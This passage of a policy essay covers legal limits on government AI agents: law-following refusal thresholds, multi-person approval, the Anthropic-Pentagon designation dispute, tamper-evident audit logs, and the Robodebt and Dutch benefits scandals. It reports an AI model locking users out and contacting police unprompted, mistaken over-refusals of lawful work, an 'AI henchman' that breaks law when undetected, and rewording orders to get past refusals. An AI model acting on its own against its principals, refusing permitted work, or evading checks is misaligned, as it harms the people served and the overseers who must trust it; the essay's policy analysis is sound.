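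The government supported extending the trial before the committee's findings were public. Parliament included an extension until March 2027 in a law on transport security, but the Constitutional Council struck it out on 24 April 2025 because it had too little to do with the original bill, so the trial lapsed. In early 2026, Parliament adopted a law for the 2030 Winter Olympics that included a new extension until the end of 2027.

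There is a reasonable case for keeping parts of this system, since early warning of a crowd crush can save lives, but the extension also covered the functions that had failed. A trial law should state in advance what result each function must achieve, and end any function that falls short. Otherwise parliament is free to ignore the evaluation. The equipment also makes later expansion easier, because adding facial recognition to cameras whose footage is already analysed may need little more than new software and a new vote.

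### Retention

Old data becomes more revealing as models improve. AI can now easily analyse messages that an agency collected in 2022 and had no staff to read, and the usual five-year limit on keeping Section 702 data leaves time to do so. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* points out that Congress told agencies to "minimize" what they keep and use about Americans. In practice, analysts delete an American's irrelevant messages when they come across them, so a message that nobody opens stays in the database and can be searched later.

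An AI model that can label messages for intelligence value can also find, just as cheaply, those that involve Americans and have no such value. Congress could require agencies to run this check within weeks of collection, hold the messages it finds briefly in a sealed store in case of mistakes, and then delete them. A message's importance sometimes appears only years later, when one of the writers becomes a suspect, and agencies will object to deletion on those grounds. But the same argument would justify keeping everything about everyone. A judge could instead approve longer storage for a named investigation.

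### Use

Limits on use matter most when all the earlier limits have failed. Prosecutors must tell defendants when evidence comes from Section 702 surveillance, yet Hasbajrami did not get full notice until after he was sentenced. Many uses never reach a trial. An official might order a tax audit, refuse a visa or stop someone at an airport because of a flag, and the person may never find out why. Investigators can also use secret data as a tip, then gather the same evidence by ordinary means and show the court only that version.

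Since 2016, Germany's Constitutional Court has generally let police use data from an intrusive method for a new purpose only if the law would also let them collect it for that purpose by an equally intrusive method. Under this test, police could use material from a counterterrorism wiretap to help solve a murder but not to investigate benefit fraud. The test is easier to apply than a ban on "misuse", and it removes much of the incentive to collect too much.

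An agency that penalises someone outside the courtroom partly because of surveillance data should also have to record that fact and tell the person, after a delay if an investigation is still running. No official should detain, dismiss or fine anybody on a model's flag alone. With 3.4 million false alarms for 3,000 real targets, the law should treat a flag as at most a reason to look for evidence.

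## Setting legal limits on AI systems that do the state's work

A law can forbid police from detaining people solely because a model flagged them, but someone still has to refuse if a minister orders it anyway. In South Korea, an army commander refused a similar order, and his soldiers stayed out of the parliamentary chamber. If AI agents take over such jobs, the refusal will have to come from their training, limits on who may instruct them, or people who must approve their actions.

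### What an official risks by obeying

American soldiers have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders, even from the president, and civil servants have a right to refuse them, though the extent of that right is unclear. Those who obey such orders can be prosecuted or sued, but neither threat would deter an AI agent. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) use the term "AI henchman" for an agent that is loyal to its boss and obeys the law only to keep that boss out of trouble. Such an agent would break the law when detection was unlikely.

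Victims could also lose their legal remedies. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to withhold a prisoner's medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. If the warden is human, the prisoner can sue him under a federal civil rights law, and the state will probably pay the damages. But an AI warden is not a "person" under that law, and the medical staff acted on a forged note. If the state is also immune, the prisoner has nobody to sue. A legislature could close this gap by letting victims sue the government directly for what its agents do. But damages come after the harm, and they will not deter a leader who expects to control the courts.

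### The law-following AI proposal

O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to require that AI agents in high-stakes government work refuse unlawful actions, whoever orders them. The agent would otherwise stay loyal to the person instructing it. It would have legal duties but need no rights. Current models can read statutes and judgments in ordinary language, so developers can train an agent to obey the law in general and let it look up the rule that applies. Earlier scholars assumed that programmers would have to translate each statute into code.

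The agent would not have to obey every law. The proposal focuses on the central parts of constitutional and criminal law and basic rules on civil wrongs, but leaves the exact list open. For government systems, a drafter could start with constitutional rights, the statutes on detention, surveillance, elections and the use of force, and crimes such as murder, torture and falsifying records. Many crimes depend on intent, which is hard to attribute to software. A court could infer intent from the agent's instructions and written reasoning, or ask instead whether a reasonable person with the same information would have expected the harm.

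An agent also needs a method for deciding what the law means. If it relies on its own reading, it might act on a theory no court has accepted. It could instead predict how a court would rule. *Law-Following AI* warns that the prediction must leave out bribed judges, hidden evidence and the chance of a presidential pardon, because none of these makes an act lawful. Prediction works badly for rules that bind the executive but rarely reach a court, so those questions should go to a human lawyer.

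The authors accept that an agent should sometimes take an action that may turn out to be illegal, since the law is often uncertain. They do not set a threshold. One reasonable design would vary it with the harm a mistake would do and how easily anyone could undo it. These figures are only an illustration:

| Action | Proceed if the chance of illegality is | Ask a lawyer | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
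| Correct an address in a benefits file | Below 20% | 20–60% | Above 60% |
| Stop a benefit | Below 5% | 5–30% | Above 30% |
| Help detain someone | Below 1% | 1–10% | Above 10% |

Whether an agent should also report an unlawful order is a harder question. In tests Anthropic published in May 2025, its model Claude Opus 4 sometimes locked users out of systems or emailed journalists and the police when it had tools, an instruction to act boldly and evidence of serious wrongdoing by those users. A government AI agent that did this could ruin innocent officials because it misunderstood their actions. A statute could instead limit reports to one recipient, such as an inspector general, and to attempts at a short list of grave acts.

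An agency would have to show that an AI agent had reached a minimum score on a test of law-following before using it in a sensitive role, just as the FBI generally does not hire people with felony convictions. *Law-Following AI* adds that Congress could make any official act by an untested agent void. Someone facing an expulsion order could then defeat it without proving what went wrong inside the model. Voiding should apply only to acts that take something away from people, because otherwise a missed test could cancel millions of pension payments. A body outside the agency should run the test, and repeat it whenever someone retrains the model or changes its standing instructions.

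### One order, step by step

Suppose an American official gives an AI agent access to police and phone records and asks it to identify the organisers of Saturday's march so that officers can detain them on Friday night.

The agent first splits the order into searching the records, drawing up the list and enabling the arrests. It then looks up the rules for each. The constitution protects peaceful assembly. An arrest requires probable cause to believe that the person has committed a crime, and organising a march is not a crime. Since *Chatrie*, a search of phone location records generally needs a warrant. The Privacy Act restricts keeping files on how people use their freedom of speech.

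Next, the agent checks for facts that would change the answer, such as a warrant or evidence of planned violence. If it finds none, it might estimate a 98 percent chance that a court would hold the detentions unlawful, far above the 10 percent limit. It refuses to make the list or close substitutes, such as a ranking of people by how many marchers follow them online. It explains why and offers to help lawfully, for example by contacting the permit holder about road closures. It also sends a report if the statute requires one.

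The official may then say that the organisers plan to burn down a police station. Without evidence, this claim should not change what the agent does. If there is evidence against two named people, the agent can help draft a warrant application for those two, and a judge will decide. If a valid emergency decree has banned the march and allowed detention without charge, the agent may have to comply, unless the law reserves that decision to a human judge.

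The official could also divide the work among several agents. One could collect the names on permit applications, another could look up addresses, and a third could schedule patrol cars, and each request would look harmless. Training alone will not solve this, because no agent is given the whole plan. The law could require every list of people for police action to state its purpose and legal basis, and agents could refuse to use a list that does not.

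### Objections to relying on refusal

Many abuses of power, such as auditing only the president's critics, are arguably lawful. O'Keefe and colleagues do not claim that obeying the law is enough, and they list repression by authoritarian governments as an unsolved problem, since an agent that strictly followed a dictator's laws would serve the dictator well. But in a democracy, an agent could spot some selective enforcement better than a human clerk could. American law already forbids singling people out for prosecution because of their speech. Defendants can rarely prove that this happened, but an agent that received the selection criteria would have the proof in its instructions.

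Government lawyers can also interpret the law to suit what officials want to do. In August 2002 the US Justice Department advised that physical pain amounted to torture only if it was as intense as the pain of organ failure or death. The department withdrew the opinion in 2004, after CIA interrogators had relied on it. An executive order of February 2025 tells federal employees not to advance a legal interpretation as the government's position if it contradicts the president's or the attorney general's. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether a law-following agent would intrude on the president's power to interpret the law for the executive. Congress could reduce that risk by writing the limit as a condition on what software its money may buy. It should also describe the worst acts concretely, such as detaining a member of Congress before a vote, so that less depends on interpretation.

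Models misjudge the law too. On LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, GPT-4 applied rules to facts correctly 82.2 percent of the time, and the tested models recalled the rules correctly only 59.2 percent of the time. Newer models are much better, but even small error rates produce many mistakes at a government's scale. Suppose agents receive 100,000 orders a day, of which 50 are unlawful, and refuse 95 percent of the unlawful orders and 1 percent of the lawful ones. They would rightly refuse about 48 orders and wrongly refuse about 1,000, so 95 percent of refusals would be mistakes. Reviewing every refusal, at 20 minutes each, would take about 44 lawyers. A national government could afford that, but a ministry without such reviewers would soon demand an agent that never refused.

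Copies of one model make the same mistake everywhere, and a single judge's ruling could change how every AI agent in the country behaves. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that panels of district judges, chosen at random from around the country, could hear disputes about the law governing these agents.

In defence, a mistaken refusal could lead to deaths. In a milder civilian case in 2025, an ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's model Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic and its partners worked with the agency to fix the problem, but a commander in the middle of an operation could not wait for that. Armed forces can reduce the danger by testing a system on realistic orders beforehand and letting people take over when it refuses. Developers should also have to disclose every refusal they have trained into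 a military model. Lawfare, a legal website, reports that undisclosed guardrails were among the government's fears about Anthropic.

Finally, the people who design the model are unelected. In early 2024, Google's Gemini generated images of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943, and many people concluded that the company's political values had shaped the product. *Law-Following AI* argues that statutes have more legitimacy than values chosen by developers, because elected legislators wrote them and courts can settle what they mean. This is a good reason to base the limits on statutes, but somebody must still choose the questions that test whether a system follows them and grade its answers. The legislature should therefore approve the test and publish most of it.

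### How often models refuse

Some evidence suggests that people show less restraint when they delegate a task to a machine, and that machines refuse improper orders less often than people do. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues ran 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In one task, people earned money by reporting die rolls. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but only 12 to 16 percent were honest when they could give a machine a general goal, such as favouring profit over accuracy. Language models were also more likely than human agents to carry out plainly dishonest instructions. The stakes were small and the models are now old, but an official who would never write an unlawful order might still tell an AI agent to "get the crowd numbers down" without asking how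 it would do so.

*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and Neudert, 2026) tested whether 17 models from eight companies would help authoritarian states' campaigns to influence opinion abroad. The requests drew on more than 2,100 real operations and were worded in four ways. Most models helped at least some of the time. Some invented details that made the result more harmful than the original claim, while others complied but toned the claim down. A count of refusals would miss both behaviours.

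A model's refusals can also help a government suppress dissent. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) uses 96 requests for authoritarian harm, 12 in each of eight categories that include election manipulation, military coups and the suppression of opponents. Another 144 requests, in English, Chinese and French, test whether rewording gets past a refusal. A further experiment uses 216 political combinations and 12 harmless controls, varying whether a request could lead to collective action, whether it favours the government, and whether it concerns China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. This design can show whether a model refuses to help a protester but helps a censor. The subtitle states the paper's argument, that authoritarian information control "reproduces in language-model guardrails".

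A model's response may also depend on who makes a request and in what language. *PowerBench* (2026) measures how much a model helps users who want to shift power, and whether that depends on their nationality, their language or whether they are people or AI agents. It cites Piedrahita and colleagues (2026), who found that eight models, some from American companies, favoured democratic values overall but became more favourable to authoritarian figures when prompted in Mandarin. A deployment test should therefore cover every language an agency uses and present the same order as coming from a clerk, a general and a president.

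The test should also cover repeated attempts. If a model refuses an unlawful order 95 percent of the time and each rewording has an independent chance of success, there is a 64 percent chance that the model will comply at least once in 20 attempts. After refusing a grave order, a system should stop accepting new versions of it until someone outside the office has reviewed the case.

### Where a limit can sit

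| Form of limit | Who can change it | What follows a breach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | The legislature | A court can stop the use, if someone can sue | Takes time and a majority |
| Executive directive | The president or a minister | Internal discipline | The leader it restrains can revoke it |
| Procurement contract | The two parties | The company can sue or end the contract | The company may never learn of the breach |
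| Developer's published rules | The developer | The model refuses, if the training worked | Governments can ask for a different model |
| Approval by several people | Whoever wrote the approval rule | The order does not run | The leader may choose the approvers |

A directive is quick to write and can go into technical detail, but it offers little protection against the person who signs it. Joe Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, and Donald Trump revoked it on the first day of his second term. Directives can also remove limits across a whole department, as when the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered on 9 January 2026 that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". A statute also binds the next president, so the most serious limits belong in statute. Directives can specify testing methods and be updated as the models change.

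Developers' own rules already set some of these limits. *PowerBench* notes that Anthropic's policies prohibit help with the illegitimate concentration of power, and OpenAI's prohibit eroding civic participation. Under Anthropic's published constitution, Claude should refuse such help even if Anthropic asks for it. But the constitution covers the company's general models, and Anthropic says that some specialised models do not fully fit it. A government buyer should have to publish which rules its own version follows.

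### Approval by several people

A statute can require several people to approve a dangerous order before the system will carry it out. Software can enforce this by giving each approver a cryptographic key and running the order only when enough of them have signed it. The number of signatures required matters a great deal. Suppose there are three approvers, each with a 20 percent chance of agreeing to an unlawful order and a 90 percent chance of being reachable in time to approve a lawful one.

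| Signatures needed | Unlawful order goes ahead | Lawful order goes ahead in time |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 48.8% | 99.9% |
| Two of three | 10.4% | 97.2% |
| All three | 0.8% | 72.9% |

Nixon was roughly in the position of the first row, since he could ask one official after another until someone agreed. Requiring two of three signatures looks like a reasonable compromise for urgent decisions, and requiring all three for decisions that can wait a day.

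These figures assume that the approvers decide independently, which they will not do if one leader appointed them all. American nuclear forces have a two-person rule that prevents any single crew member from launching a weapon, but it does not restrain the president, who can order a launch without anyone else's approval. For mass detention or the use of troops at home, the approvers should include someone the leader cannot dismiss, such as a judge or an opposition member of an oversight committee. The same people should have to approve changes to an AI agent's standing instructions, because a leader who can rewrite those alone does not need to order unlawful acts case by case.

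### The Anthropic dispute

Vendor use limits are contract terms by which an AI company forbids certain uses of its system, including by governments. Their first major test began in the autumn of 2025. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and the company had a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. While negotiating to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

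The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a meeting on 24 February 2026 between Hegseth and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

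The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its notice, the official who had written the justification emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

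Hegseth had designated the company under two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. The courts disagreed:

| | District court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, on defence procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the government, 25 September, by two votes to one |
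| Did the law allow it? | No | Yes |
| Why did the government act? | To punish criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

Section 3252 defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. A Lawfare commentary traces the law to an incident in which a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into Pentagon networks. Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and nearly all its evidence dated from after Hegseth's announcement. If the company was dangerous, it made little sense to threaten to use the Defense Production Act or to hold later talks on using its new model, Mythos. Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated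 against Anthropic's speech and denied it a fair process. She also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the court weighed possible losses to one company against judicial management of military AI during an active conflict. In September it upheld the designation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a security risk. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that the government had harmed the company, but he saw no causal link between the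 speech and the harm. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reports that he relied on the timeline, since the Pentagon had worked with Anthropic through two years of such advocacy and acted only when the contract talks failed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because, in her view, the statute did not authorise the action.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without requiring evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to other kinds of threat. The former CIA director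 Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians have backed the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

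Even if Anthropic won completely, the limits that vendors place on government use of their AI would remain weak. Lin found that the two restrictions were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it might never have learned of a breach. Such limits also last only while the government needs that supplier. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic.

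### Who should set the limits

The government's best argument is that voters choose the president and Congress, who decide what the armed forces may do, while nobody elected Amodei. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, grants that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical systems keeping control over lawful military uses. A company that can forbid surveillance could later forbid the defence of an ally. A Pentagon official said that Anthropic had expected officers to call it in real time for exceptions. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail. But a contract term cannot shut down a model, so that fear applies better to trained refusals.

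Anthropic's best argument is that an "all lawful uses" standard protects people only as well as the law does. Amodei told the Pentagon that AI enables surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". The law does have such gaps, since agencies can still buy much of the data they would need a warrant to demand. On weapons, Anthropic claimed knowledge of its own product, not authority over the military. It said Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

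The government is right about who should have the final say, but Congress is the elected body best placed to exercise it, and a defence secretary's contract template is a poor substitute for a statute. Congress could enact versions of both restrictions, with its own definitions of mass surveillance and of the human decision required before lethal force. The rules would then bind every supplier, so no department could escape them by switching companies. Until Congress acts, companies should remain free to refuse a use, and the government should remain free to buy elsewhere. Procurement law should forbid any further penalty unless there is evidence of sabotage or deceit, because a company that risks losing all its customers for refusing will probably not refuse.

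## Recording and checking what an automated government does

A legal limit on government AI works only if somebody outside the agency can find out when officials break it. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, and *When the Guardrails Come Off* (Ryan, 2026) raises the same problem about the deal OpenAI signed afterwards. Because the systems run on classified networks, the public cannot independently check whether the promised safeguards work. Ryan wants legislators to create technical review bodies whose staff hold security clearances. Such a body would need complete records, the right to read them, and somebody with the power to act on what it finds.

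### From the log to the remedy

If an AI agent stops a family's housing benefit, the log should show who instructed the agent, which version of the model ran, what data it read, what it did and who approved the decision. An auditor can then rerun the case with one fact changed, such as the family's nationality, and see whether the result changes.

| Link in the chain | A rule that could work | How an executive can break it |
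|---|---|---|
| What officials record | Every instruction, data source, action and approval | Run the request on a system that keeps no log |
| Who keeps the log | An office that answers to parliament gets a copy within seconds | Keep the only copy |
| Who may read it | Auditors read everything, opposition committee members can demand any file, and citizens see their own | Refuse auditors security clearances |
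| What triggers an alert | Listed events go to the auditor, a court and a committee at the same time | Send alerts only to the minister |
| Who can order a stop | An inspector for 72 hours, then a judge | Dismiss the inspector |
| How a citizen gets redress | Notice, reasons, a human review, and repayment for everyone in the same position | Settle with the few who sue |

Software can make tampering visible by adding a short code to each log entry, computed from that entry and the previous code. Anyone who alters an old entry changes every later code, and an outside office that holds the original codes will notice. But this method cannot reveal an action that nobody logged. In March 2025, senior US officials discussed air strikes on Yemen in a Signal group chat, with some messages set to delete automatically, and an official could just as easily send a request to an AI through a private account.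 Payment systems and police databases should therefore refuse any AI agent's command that arrives without a receipt showing it was logged.

Forethought proposes that Congress make these logs federal records and require software to send alerts about suspicious behaviour to a body such as the surveillance court or a congressional committee. It also notes that government contracts often forbid AI companies to keep any data, so those companies have no second copy. Federal record status alone would not protect the logs, because the president can dismiss the national archivist, as Trump did in February 2025.

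The list of alerts should be short. It could cover turning off the log, rewriting an agent's standing instructions, selecting people by their political activity, and repeatedly rewording an order that an agent has refused. Alerts miss whatever the drafters did not foresee, so auditors should also check decisions at random. If one decision in 500 is abusive, a random sample of 200 has a 33 percent chance of including at least one, and a sample of 1,500 has a 95 percent chance.

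Deciding who can order a stop is harder, at least in the United States. In 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in the case of Rebecca Slaughter, a dismissed member of the Federal Trade Commission, that presidents have unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, is safer from such pressure because the president cannot remove its head. For the same reason, the Supreme Court held in 1986 that its head may not exercise executive power. Congress could let the GAO hold the log and let a judge order the stop. But in 2002 a federal judge threw out the GAO's suit for the records of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, ruling that the GAO had no standing. Affected people and campaign groups should therefore also have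 the right to apply for the order.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and used simple arithmetic, not advanced AI. It compared the income that welfare recipients had reported to the benefits agency each fortnight with their tax records. The tax records gave only annual totals, so the software divided the year's income by 26. If someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then spent six months on benefits with no income, averaging gave them A$1,000 in every fortnight, so they seemed to have hidden A$13,000. They then had to disprove the debt, often with payslips that were several years old. Staff had previously checked about 20,000 mismatches a year. At its height, the scheme sent about 20,000 letters a week.

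The Federal Court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

Several checks failed before one worked. In 2014, government lawyers advised that averaging did not fit the law. The national ombudsman investigated in 2017 but did not settle whether the scheme was legal, and a royal commission later found that officials had misled the ombudsman's office. From March 2017, some members of the appeals tribunal ruled that debts based on averaging had no legal basis. The tribunal did not publish those rulings and the government did not appeal, so each ruling helped only the person who brought the case. Victoria Legal Aid then brought a test case for Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had seized. In November 2019, more than four years after the scheme began, the government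 conceded that her debt was unlawful. It later repaid the money and added A$112 million in a class action settlement, and in 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. Families could lose a whole year's childcare benefit over a missing signature or a small unpaid fee, and many had to repay tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 the authority used software to score applications for risk, and the software raised the score if an applicant had foreign nationality. Staff who reviewed a high-scoring file could not see why its score was high.

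The courts were part of the problem, because the highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing repayments until October 2019. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote in a memo that the authority had wronged one group of parents and should compensate them, but her superiors set it aside. Parents who asked for their files received pages of blacked-out text. A lawyer for some of the families, the national ombudsman, two members of parliament and reporters at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws eventually exposed the scandal. A parliamentary inquiry condemned the authorities in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned a month later, more than three years after the ombudsman had called for compensation. The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Each is entitled to at least €30,000, which comes to more than €1.2 billion in total.

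A court corrected the Australian scheme after the ombudsman had failed to, while in the Netherlands the ombudsman, parliament and the press succeeded after the courts had failed. Drafters cannot know in advance which check will work, so they need several independent ones. In both countries, government lawyers had identified the problem years before anyone fixed it. The law could require an agency to send the auditor any internal advice that an automated system is unlawful. Ministers might respond by asking for less written advice, so the law should also require a written legal opinion before any system starts taking money from people.

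### Who is still watching in Washington

Inspectors general work inside US agencies but report to both Congress and the agency's head. President Trump has dismissed nearly 20 of them and withheld money from the council that coordinates their work, according to *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026). He dismissed many of them on one night in January 2025, without the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. In September 2025, a federal judge ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors who had sued, because the president could give notice and dismiss them again.

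Inspector general offices in Cabinet departments are on average 19 percent smaller than at the end of 2024, and they are producing fewer reports (Newhouse, 2026, *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval*). *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’* (Katz and Alms, 2026) describes cancelled reports and deleted web pages. GAO's *Violation of the Time Limit Imposed by the Federal Vacancies Reform Act* records that the Education Department exceeded the legal time limit for having an acting inspector general. An acting inspector general who wants the permanent job has a reason to avoid displeasing the president.

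Newhouse (2026), in *Despite firings, acting IG says it’s “the best time”*, quotes an acting inspector general who welcomes the new focus on fraud. Fraud investigations are useful, but an office that is good at catching people who cheat the government can still avoid investigating the official who runs the department.

The inspectors' council has faults too. The GAO found that it often missed requirements when investigating misconduct claims against inspectors general. Supporters of a House Republican bill to abolish the council cite this finding (Newhouse, 2026, *Inspector general group would be axed under new House GOP bill*). Former leaders of the council want to reform it instead (Newhouse, 2026, *Inspectors general are facing an identity crisis*). Reform seems better, because abolishing the council would not improve those investigations unless another independent body took them over.

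The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which checks how surveillance affects Americans' rights, has only one of its five members left and needs three to conduct oversight business. Trump removed its three Democrats in early 2025, leaving only Beth Williams, a Republican. Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) reports that a judge overturned two of the dismissals that May, and that FBI Director Kash Patel had closed the FBI office that looked for misuse of surveillance. The D.C. Circuit (2025) put the judge's order on hold in July. James (2026) was still arguing the dismissed members' side in November 2026, in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, but the *Slaughter* ruling makes their case much harder to win.

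The board can still publish staff reports because, according to Williams, it adopted a policy in October 2024, while it had a quorum, that allows them as long as one member remains. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) was published under this policy in April. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) describes the report as largely favourable and quotes its warning that agencies could miss threats if they search too seldom for Americans. An ACLU lawyer told Nextgov that nobody should take the report seriously, which goes too far because the warning may be right. But Williams, who dissented from the board's critical 2023 report, is now the only member, so no one else on the board can record a disagreement.

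### Whistleblowers

An American intelligence employee who wants to warn Congress must normally start with an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to Congress. In August 2019 an employee complained that Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it on the Justice Department's advice. Congress received it after about six weeks, largely because Atkinson had told the intelligence committees that it existed. Trump dismissed Atkinson in April 2020.

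Other federal employees who face retaliation for reporting wrongdoing can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. The board lacked a quorum from 2017 to 2022, so thousands of cases piled up. Michigan Public's *Appeals court hands Trump a victory* (2025) reports that an appeals court let Trump dismiss a board member, Cathy Harris, without a reason the law allowed. The day after *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court refused to hear a challenge to that ruling, according to Law360. In September 2025, Hegseth promised to end anonymous complaints at the Pentagon. *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about inspector-general independence* (Newhouse, 2025) reports that lawmakers of both parties worried that the administration's moves would discourage whistleblowers.

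Forethought recommends letting national security whistleblowers speak to Congress. To make this work, the law should let them go straight to committee members and staff with the right clearances, without telling their agency. Some complaints will be mistaken and a few may expose secrets, but those staff already handle secrets, and agency heads should not decide whether Congress hears complaints about their own agencies.

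### Public registers

Outsiders can challenge a system only if they know it exists. Several governments list their algorithms in public registers, but the lists have big gaps. Britain made entries compulsory for central departments in February 2024 and had published only 33 by January 2025. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit found 433 AI systems in 70 public bodies, with 5 percent of them listed in the national register. Canada opened a register in November 2025 with more than 400 systems. The registers have grown, but their biggest gaps are still in the areas where the state has the most power. The American inventory excludes the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, and the EU's AI Act puts entries for many police and migration systems in a part of the EU register that the public cannot see.

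A finance ministry could close much of the gap by refusing to pay for any system that lacks an entry. Secret systems could go on a separate list for the parliamentary committee that supervises the agency.

### How a successor could learn the checks

All these measures make government easier to inspect. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, argues that they can also make power easier to abuse after a change of government. The argument takes the form of a mathematical model with three stages:

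1. The state sets its safeguards. They limit how many versions of a proposal officials can submit for review, separate the reviewers from the people who carry out decisions, and allow courts and others to reverse abuses quickly.
2. Under pressure to save money, the government adopts AI. It chooses how much official work goes through the system and how far to standardise the review. More automation requires more standardisation, because human reviewers cannot examine every doubtful case.
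3. A successor takes over the whole arrangement. With probability δ (delta) the successor is an autocrat, and otherwise a democrat.

The review marks each proposed action "pass" or "flag", but many actions are neither clearly legal nor clearly illegal. An autocrat can break the law openly or search these unclear cases for actions that weaken democracy but still pass.

If a leader wants to use a licensing agency against opponents, human officers might object or leak. With an automated review, a few loyal officials can submit a draft, see why the system flagged it, and revise it until it passes. The more consistent the review is, the more they learn from each attempt, and a trick that works in one office will probably work in others.

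Standardised auditing therefore has two effects. It makes open violations easier to detect, but this benefit shrinks once auditors already catch most of them. It also makes lawful-looking abuse easier to plan, and past some point this effect dominates. In the simplest version of the model, the chance that lawful-looking abuse succeeds is

1 − e^−(μ₀ + η × x × s)

where x is the scale of automation, s is the degree of standardisation, μ₀ is the risk that exists without automation, and η measures how much automation adds to the risk. Better safeguards lower both μ₀ and η.

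The following numbers are made up to show the pattern: μ₀ is 0.05, η × x is 0.5, and open abuse succeeds 60 percent of the time without standardisation and 3 percent of the time with full standardisation.

| Standardisation (s) | Open abuse succeeds | Lawful-looking abuse succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 5% | 62% |
| 0.25 | 28% | 16% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 26% | 36% |
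| 0.75 | 6% | 35% | 39% |
| 1 | 3% | 42% | 44% |

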